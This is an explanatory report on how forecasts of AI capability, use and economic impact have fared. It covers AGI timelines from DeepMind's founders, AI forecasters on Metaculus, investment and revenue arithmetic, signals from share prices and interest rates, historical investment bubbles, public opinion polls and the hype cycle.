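We can't score these dates for decades, but we can learn from how much they changed. A forecaster who expected to move the date 13 years earlier next year should have moved it already. Estimates that use all the available evidence should therefore be as likely to move later as earlier. A large move in one direction can happen by chance or because of a surprise, and ChatGPT, released between the two surveys, was a surprise. But Sarma and colleagues find the same movement on forecasting platforms and in models based on computing power.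 On Metaculus, a platform where anyone can submit forecasts, estimates for some definitions of general AI went from 50 years away to five. Forecasters had probably been too slow to take the trend seriously.

It is also odd that researchers put full automation 69 years after the date when machines can do every task better than people. Some of this gap may be a sensible allowance for slow adoption, since firms took decades to replace steam engines. But slow adoption alone can't explain so long a gap, because the machines could help speed up adoption. Some of the gap probably comes from the wording of the questions.

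### Has use lagged behind forecasts?

Forecasts may underestimate AI's capability while overestimating its use and economic effect. The 2022 tournament offers some support for this pattern from outside AI. Participants who underestimated AI benchmarks overestimated technologies that need factories and customers. The median superforecaster expected plants to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide directly from the air in 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million. The plants captured 0.01 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50.

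The evidence on AI use is more mixed. The median expert on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel forecast that generative AI would assist 18 per cent of American work hours in 2030, up from about 4.1 per cent in late 2024. To reach that on a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100 per cent, the ratio of assisted to unassisted hours would have to grow by about 31 per cent a year. The curve passes 6.0 per cent in spring 2026 and 6.5 per cent in August, while actual use was 6.3 and 5.3 per cent. Use was on the experts' path until the summer and has since dropped below it, though one survey wave is weak evidence.

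If the same forecast is right, AI will assist 18 per cent of working hours by the end of 2030. With the field experiments' gains of 15 to 30 per cent, that would make output per hour 2.7 to 5.4 per cent higher than without AI, compared with 0.9 to 1.9 per cent at the spring's level of use. The increase would add about 0.4 to 0.8 percentage points a year to productivity growth, which is several times Acemoglu's estimate but well short of a transformed economy. This calculation assumes that AI keeps helping people in the same way, so it doesn't cover agents that do whole tasks alone.

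There are counterexamples on both sides. Some forecasts of capability were too high: Hinton expected AI to outperform radiologists within five or ten years, and the 2025 forecasters were too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified. In Metaculus' *How many problems solved by AI*, 118 forecasters predicted how many problems on Epoch AI's open list AI would have solved by 1 May 2026. They gave a 29 per cent chance to exactly two and 8 per cent to more than two, which left about 63 per cent for one or fewer, the correct outcome. If the question had closed a few months later, the more sceptical forecasters might well have been wrong.

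Some forecasts of AI use were too low. Waymo reached more cities in 2026 than Brooks had expected, and generative AI already assists a larger share of work hours than the share of tasks that Acemoglu's formula allows after ten years. Forecasts of OpenAI's revenue were also too low. Revenue is closer to use than to capability because it counts what customers pay.

Scoring forecasts before their deadlines also biases the results towards finding that AI is beating them. A forecast that something will happen by 2040 can be settled in 2026 only if it has happened by then. If AI were progressing more slowly than the panel expected, nobody could yet prove it from the Millennium problems. The tournament's 38 questions avoid this bias because they all had fixed dates.

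How AI has compared with forecasts depends on who made them. AI capability has clearly exceeded the forecasts of cautious people, such as superforecasters in 2022 and academic researchers in surveys, but has roughly matched or fallen short of those of enthusiasts. Expert panels' forecasts of AI use have been about right, while executives who promised fleets of robotaxis were wrong by years. There are too few dated forecasts of AI's effect on output to judge their accuracy, and the best of them, such as executives' three-year expectations for productivity, can't be checked until about 2029.

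### Hassabis, Legg and general AI

The boldest current forecasts come from the founders of Google DeepMind. The Free Press Journal reported in October 2026 that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) within two to three years, which means between late 2028 and late 2029. Digg reported that on 25 November Shane Legg, another founder, put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50 per cent, with a provisional estimate of 65 per cent.

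The two colleagues are forecasting different things, so their dates can differ by a year or more without contradicting each other. Legg's minimal version is a system that can do the kinds of mental work that people typically can. Hassabis means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, including the originality behind great scientific discoveries. He has proposed training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and testing whether it can derive general relativity, which Albert Einstein completed in 1915. Most people would fail that test, so a system could meet Legg's definition and still fall far short of Hassabis's.

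Legg's forecast is easier to score because it has a probability and a date. The table lists it beside a question from the 2022 tournament about whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists.

| Forecast | Probability | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg: Minimal AGI before 2028 | 65% | 0.12 | 0.42 |
| Tournament experts: AGI by 2030 | 9% | 0.83 | 0.01 |
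| Tournament superforecasters: AGI by 2030 | 1% | 0.98 | 0.0001 |

The forecasts in both tournament rows could score very badly, while Legg gave up the chance of a very good score to avoid a very bad one. Whoever applies Legg's definition settles the first question, and Bostrom's opinion settles the second.

Hassabis and Legg have reasons to be optimistic. Their company sells AI, competes for researchers and needs its owner to keep paying for data centres, and confident forecasts help with all three. Such forecasts can also bring the date closer by attracting money and talent. These incentives don't make them wrong, however. They see unreleased systems that outsiders don't, and Legg made his forecast before the boom. In 2011, when DeepMind was a tiny company, he gave a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2028. Most researchers thought that absurd then, but it is now near the middle of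 the debate. Sceptics have incentives too, since a pessimist who never gives a date can't be proved wrong, and "no earlier than" forecasts like Brooks's are nearly as hard to disprove.

How forecasters define what they are predicting matters as much as their incentives. Sarma and colleagues distinguish a capability, its deployment and the transformation of society, and find that much of the apparent disagreement about dates comes from people forecasting different things. Definitions do not explain all of the disagreement, because people in the same organisation using the same data and definition still reach very different conclusions.

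### AI systems as forecasters

AI can now compete in these contests as well as be their subject. Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* explains that forecasting is a good test because a model can't have seen the outcomes of future events during training, whereas it may have seen the answers to an exam. The institute's test, ForecastBench, compares models with a group of superforecasters from 2024.

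Metaculus compares professional forecasters with AI systems on the same new questions. On questions from May to August 2026, a team of ten professionals led a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap was similarly small in the spring, but a year before that it was 20 points, according to Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. The scores are logarithmic, so a gap of 20 points means that the professionals typically gave about 22 per cent more probability to what happened (e^0.2 = 1.22). A gap of 0.26 points means about a quarter of 1 per cent more. In September, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines that no AI had won before.

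Experts had expected this to take longer. According to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, the median superforecaster in the Forecasting Research Institute's panel thought AI would beat the superforecasters' baseline on ForecastBench by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033. Metaculus is a different test, but a tie there suggests that even 2028 may be too late.

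Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions to clients, disputes that AI has caught up. Its *Not So Fast* reports that AI has not equalled the company's forecasters in client work, though the sample is small. It also cites professional forecasters' large lead over AI on Metaculus, but that lead has since disappeared. Good Judgment stands to lose from good AI forecasters, so its doubts deserve as much scrutiny as the claims of Google DeepMind, which stands to gain from good AI.

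Other data lend some support to its caution. *The copier line*, an analysis of ForecastBench, looks at questions on which AI systems could see the current price on a prediction market. A system that copied the price would have matched the market. Of 527 AI entries, 437 did significantly worse than copying would have, far more than chance could produce. According to the analysis, ForecastBench's results also fit parity with superforecasters better than a clear AI lead.

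## How much investors and the public already expect

Few investors publish forecasts of AI, but their spending and the prices they pay show what they expect. Anyone who calls AI underhyped is claiming either that even investors expect too little or that other people do. Evidence of the public's expectations comes mainly from polls, and pollsters ask more often whether AI will be good or bad than how large its effects will be.

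### Spending and revenue

Annual AI investment is approaching $1 trillion, according to a Bloomberg columnist writing in Mint. Much of it goes to Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) gives Nvidia's latest quarterly revenue as $115.8 billion, about 93 per cent of it from data centres. At that pace, its data-centre revenue would be about $430 billion a year.

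The $1 trillion figure is rough. Soto and colleagues note that the big technology companies don't separate AI from their other capital spending, so their totals are too high. But these companies increasingly lease data centres instead of building them, which leaves some AI investment out. The growth rate is less uncertain. *Measuring the AI Economy*, a Bank of Canada paper, estimates that American spending on AI computing grew by over 140 per cent a year in 2024 and 2025, while raw computing capacity grew by over 200 per cent. Spending per unit of capacity therefore fell by about a fifth each year.

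Revenue is much smaller. OpenAI's annualised revenue is about $50 billion, and in the third quarter it had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). Anthropic, its closest rival, counts sales through partners in full and OpenAI does not, so their headline revenue figures are not comparable.

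### What the chips and buildings have to earn

A lender who wants a yearly return r on a sum that the borrower repays in n equal yearly payments needs

payment = sum × r / (1 − (1 + r)^(−n))

Suppose companies spend $1 trillion in one year and want an 8 per cent return. They spend $600 billion on chips and other equipment, which last five years, and $400 billion on buildings and power supply, which last twenty.

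| | Cost | Useful life | Payment needed each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and other equipment | $600 billion | 5 years | $150 billion |
| Buildings and power supply | $400 billion | 20 years | $41 billion |
| Total | $1 trillion | | $191 billion |

If electricity, staff and other running costs use up half of revenue, customers have to pay about $380 billion a year to cover a single year's investment. OpenAI's revenue is about an eighth of that. Even if all other AI sellers together took in three times as much as OpenAI, the total would be $200 billion, about half of what is needed. After five years of investment at this rate, the required revenue would be $1.9 trillion a year, or about 6 per cent of the American economy.

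The answer depends heavily on the assumptions. The revenue needed for one year's investment rises to about $550 billion if chips last only three years, and falls to about $290 billion if running costs take only a third of revenue. Companies such as Google and Meta also use their chips to choose which advertisements to show, which earns money that is not counted as AI revenue. The gap is therefore smaller than it looks, but still hard to eliminate. Companies that spend this much must expect AI revenue to multiply within a few years. That is not absurd, since OpenAI's third-quarter revenue was almost three times what it had been a year earlier. However, its annualised revenue has hardly grown since September.

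In April, Storm (2026) argued in *Russell's Teapot* that the AI boom was a bubble at its peak. He cited cash shortages at AI companies, a price war, trouble in private credit (lending by investment funds instead of banks), and rising energy costs and interest rates. He was at least early about the peak, since Nvidia's revenue was still doubling each year in November. Interest rates have risen further since he wrote, which raises the required payments.

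### Reading expectations from share prices

In *The Macroeconomic Effect of AI*, Blumenfeld, Hazell and colleagues (2026) used share prices to estimate how much more productive investors expect AI to make programmers. They excluded software companies and chip suppliers, whose shares rise with AI because they sell it, and studied firms such as eBay and Expedia that employ programmers in other businesses. If programmers become 32.6 per cent more productive, the same programming costs 24.6 per cent less (1 − 1/1.326).

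| | Retailer A | Retailer B |
|---|---|---|
| Programmers' share of costs | 5% | 15% |
| Saving on programming | $1.1 million | $3.3 million |
| Rise in profit | 11% | 33% |

If investors expect this, good news about AI should raise B's share price more than A's. Blumenfeld and colleagues therefore measured how strongly each firm's shares moved with an index of AI companies, after removing the influence of other factors known to move shares. They compared this with the percentage of the firm's payroll that went to programmers. According to Innovation Post's *L'effetto insospettabile*, shares moved significantly more with the index at firms that spent a higher percentage on programmers, even among firms of the same industry and size.

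They concluded that between November 2022 and the end of 2025, investors raised their valuation of programmers' future productivity by the amount that a permanent 32.6 per cent gain would justify. The gain need not have happened yet, since investors could expect 10 per cent now and much more later. In their model, a permanent gain of that size would leave GDP permanently 3.6 per cent higher, or 6.5 per cent if cheaper programming also speeds up research. Even the lower figure is more than twice the roughly 1.5 per cent in Suleyman's summary of Acemoglu, which covers all uses of AI over ten years. The estimated effect more than doubled in the first half of 2026, as coding agents spread.

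This is good evidence that investors have high expectations, but it is an imperfect measure of the productivity gains they expect. A firm's share price depends on profit, and competition may force both retailers to pass their savings on to customers. AI could also help new rivals. The Kent Clark Center's *A New Kind of AI Worry* recounts that IBM's shares fell 13 per cent on 23 February 2026 on vague worries about what AI meant for the company. Competition and new rivals would both make share prices understate the gains investors expect. Share prices could instead overstate those gains if people excited about AI buy shares in any firm that seems technologically advanced, since such firms also tend to employ many programmers.

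AlphaGalileo's *Analysis of 380 trillion AI tokens reveals how the technology is transforming* describes a study by Nicola Borri and Yukun Liu, who found that shares that tend to rise when AI use rises went on to earn higher returns. Investors may have been slow to notice these firms' prospects, or may have demanded extra return for risk. In either case, share prices would have been an imperfect measure of expected profits.

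The estimate is at least consistent with what programmers now produce. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* followed more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub. Once they had autonomous agents, they saved 180 per cent more changes to their code than without AI, but had only 50 per cent more projects and 30 per cent more software releases. The 30 per cent is close to the 32.6 per cent that investors expected at the end of 2025. Investors have since raised their expectations well above that, so they must expect further improvement.

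### Reading expectations from interest rates

Share prices are a poor guide to the most extreme possibilities. A shareholder gets nothing extra for foreseeing human extinction, and very fast growth would raise interest rates, which lowers the present value of future profits. In early 2023 Chow, Halperin and Mazlish proposed looking at long-term real interest rates (rates after inflation) instead. They used a standard equation:

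r = ρ + σg

Here r is the real interest rate and g is the economy's growth rate. ρ is how much people discount the future, including the chance that they will not be alive to enjoy it, and σ is how strongly they prefer steady consumption over time. People who expect to be much richer soon, or to die soon, have little reason to save, so borrowers have to offer them higher interest rates. With ρ = 1 per cent, σ = 1 and growth of 2 per cent a year, the real rate is 3 per cent. If everyone were sure that AI would raise growth to 30 per cent, the real rate would be 31 per cent.

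The American 30-year real interest rate ended 2022 at 1.6 per cent. Chow and colleagues concluded that either markets were badly wrong or transformative AI (AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did) was unlikely for decades. In a later model, from Maresca's *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), households' future share of AI labour depends on their wealth when the technology arrives, and one-year rates rise to between 10 and 16 per cent beforehand. This makes the low rate look like even stronger evidence that investors did not expect transformative AI soon.

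Real rates have risen a lot since 2022. The 30-year rate was 3.19 per cent on 23 November 2026, according to the German market report *US-Anleihen* (2026). If the equation held exactly and only expected growth had changed, investors would now expect annual growth about 1.6 percentage points higher than they expected in 2022. That would be a very large change by historical standards, but expected growth would still be far below 30 per cent.

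There is little evidence that AI caused the rise in real yields. At the Treasury's auction on 19 November the ten-year real yield was 2.903 per cent, the highest at such an auction since July 2002, but *US-Inflationsanleihen* (2026) links this to inflation of 3.8 per cent and an expected increase in the Federal Reserve's interest rate. The yield had risen from 2.63 to 2.92 per cent in ten days that month, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%, Setting a Benchmark for Bitcoin* (2026). That is very fast for a change in expectations about the distant future.

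Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*, tested whether AI news explains the rise in the neutral rate, the short-term real rate that investors expect once temporary shocks have passed. Their estimate of this rate has risen by about one percentage point since 2020, but it fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points over the three-day windows around major AI releases. News about government borrowing explained only about a fifth of the increase, and they call the rest a puzzle.

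In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) found a similar fall in long-term yields around 30 model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. The falls averaged more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities and lasted about six weeks. They were concentrated around releases after which Metaculus forecasters expected general AI sooner. Under Chow and colleagues' equation, good news about AI should have raised yields.

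At face value, each release lowered investors' expected consumption growth by about 0.05 points a year, or lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, by about 0.1 points. Thirty releases would have lowered expected growth by about 1.5 points, which is hard to believe when investors were paying ever more for AI shares. Andrews and Farboodi discuss other explanations. Wealthy people may receive most of the gains from AI and save them in safe bonds, which lowers yields. Faster growth could also improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* makes this case using an estimate that tax revenue rises by about 1.07 per cent for each 1 per cent rise in GDP.

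Other critics doubt that long-term rates would reveal expectations of transformative AI. Jakob (2023), in *No, the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI timelines*, argues against relying on the efficient-market hypothesis (EMH), the idea that prices reflect what investors know. A bet on short timelines pays off only once everyone is either dead or so rich that the money hardly matters, unless many ordinary savers change their minds early enough to raise rates first. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". If growth brought new medicines, for instance, people might save more now to afford them.

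Uncertainty also weakens the test, because people who fear losing out from AI may save more as a precaution, which would hold interest rates down. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) uses the amount companies are investing to infer how much growth they expect. It finds that this investment implies between 5 and 58 percentage points of extra GDP growth in total by 2030, and long-term growth averaging about 7 per cent a year, with a lot of risk. Yet the interest rate on safe assets rises by only about half a point in the paper's model. Low rates are therefore good evidence that investors are not confident of explosive growth soon, but they don't rule out that investors expect very fast growth.

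Chow and colleagues also suggested betting that real interest rates would rise, and rates did rise. At the end of 2022, a bond paying one inflation-adjusted dollar in 30 years was worth 62 cents at the going rate. At November's 30-year rate, with 26 years left, it was worth 44 cents, or 29 per cent less. Betting against such bonds would have made a large profit before costs, though probably for reasons that had little to do with AI.

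### Losing money on a technology that works

Investors can be right that a technology will transform the economy and still lose most of their money. British railway shares, the classic case, roughly doubled between 1843 and 1845, then lost about two-thirds of their value by 1850, according to Quinn and Turner's *Boom and Bust* (2020). In *Collective Hallucinations and Inefficient Markets* (2010), the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko estimates that railway construction reached nearly 7 per cent of British GDP in 1847. AI investment of $1 trillion would be about 3 per cent of American GDP, though some of that money is spent in other countries.

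The railways themselves were a success. Britain had about 2,000 miles of track open in 1843 and over 6,000 by 1850. Crafts estimates that railways added 0.26 percentage points a year to growth in output per worker from 1850 to 1870, after the crash, which adds up to about 5 per cent over the twenty years. Many lines competed for the same traffic, so passengers and shippers got much of the benefit as cheaper transport while shareholders got disappointing dividends.

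The dot-com boom of the late 1990s followed the same pattern. The Nasdaq Composite, an index dominated by technology companies, fell 78 per cent between March 2000 and October 2002 and did not return to its peak until 2015. Meanwhile, more Americans were using the internet at work, and output per hour kept growing quickly until about 2004. Most investors were right that the internet would matter, but they paid too much for particular companies, some of which disappeared.

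Even a company that survives can be a bad investment. Cisco, which made much of the equipment that carried internet traffic, was briefly the most valuable company in the world in March 2000. Its yearly revenue has since tripled, but its share price took until December 2025 to regain its 2000 peak. Nvidia now has a similar role in AI, though its profits are far larger relative to its market value than Cisco's were.

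A crash in AI shares would therefore be little evidence that AI was overhyped as a technology, though it could slow the technology down by cutting off money for data centres. In November a record net 38 per cent of fund managers said that companies were overinvesting. These managers may well believe both that AI will raise productivity and that its present owners will not profit enough from it.

### What the public expects

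Americans are wary of AI. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026), 64 per cent of adults said development was too fast and 8 per cent said it was too slow. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026) found this in all five surveys it compared. In one of them, a September poll by Quinnipiac University, 73 per cent were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, a survey of 32 countries, found that people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI, and people in Europe and North America were more nervous.

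People who work on AI expect much better results. The Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares surveys from 2024:

| View | AI experts | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the US over the next 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| AI will benefit me personally | 76% | 24% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years | 39% | 64% |

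Experts who build AI have a stake in it and may have chosen the field because they were optimistic. Their jobs also give them better tools and more practice than most people have, so they would naturally expect to benefit more.

These answers do not show that the public underhypes AI, because someone who thinks AI will destroy jobs or threaten human survival expects very large effects. Expectations about capability and productivity are a better guide, and on those the public does expect less. The median member of the public expected AI to overtake superforecasters on ForecastBench three years later than the median expert did. In a survey that Klement describes, American employees expected AI to raise productivity by 0.9 per cent over the next three years. That is the low end of the 0.9 to 1.9 per cent that AI may already have added, if it saves as much time as field experiments suggest.

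The same employees generally expected AI to create jobs, while American executives expected to cut employment in their firms by 1.2 per cent. Pew's respondents had expected job losses. They may have differed from the employees partly because Pew asked about the next twenty years, while the employees were looking three years ahead. People may also be more hopeful about their own workplace than about the country.

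### Gartner's hype cycle and Amara's law

The best-known theory of how expectations change is the hype cycle, which the consulting firm Gartner has published since 1995. On Gartner's curve, expectations climb after a breakthrough to a "peak of inflated expectations", fall into a "trough of disillusionment" as early products disappoint, and then rise more slowly to a plateau as people learn what the technology is good for. Its analysts place dozens of technologies on the curve each year, and they put generative AI at the peak in 2023 and in the trough by 2025.

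Most technologies do not follow the curve, according to researchers who have checked. *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016), by the venture capitalist Michael Mullany, reviews Gartner's charts from 2000 to 2016. Of more than 200 technologies, about 50 appeared in only one year, and only a handful, such as cloud computing and 3D printing, moved along the curve roughly as predicted. The Economist's *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (2024) estimates that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go through the whole cycle, and that six in ten of those that fall into the trough never come out. *Comparing technological hype cycles* (2013), by Van Lente, Spitters and Peine, found that expectations followed differently shaped patterns for internet telephony, gene therapy and high-temperature superconductors.

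The curve is also hard to test because Gartner's analysts decide where each technology belongs, and no single measurement corresponds to the height of expectations. For example, the use of generative AI at work was still rising in the spring of 2026, and spending on data centres grew rapidly. If there was a trough, it was in the opinions of some managers.

Amara's law is a simpler idea. Roy Amara, a president of the Institute for the Future, a research group in California, observed that people overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. People make both errors when they expect steady progress from something that spreads along an S-curve. Suppose someone predicts that a technology will reach another 4 per cent of firms every year, and compare this with the hypothetical technologies A and B, which level off at 20 and 80 per cent of firms.

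| Year | 4 | 6 | 10 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady forecast, % of firms | 16 | 24 | 40 | 60 |
| A, % of firms | 3.2 | 6.8 | 15.8 | 19.6 |
| B, % of firms | 3.6 | 9.0 | 38.6 | 73.5 |

The forecast is far too high for B in year 4 and too low in year 15, as Amara's law predicts. For A it is too high throughout. People remember the law because they apply it to technologies like B and easily forget those that turned out like A. A and B differ by less than half a percentage point in year 4, so early disappointment with a technology is no evidence that its long-run effects are underestimated.
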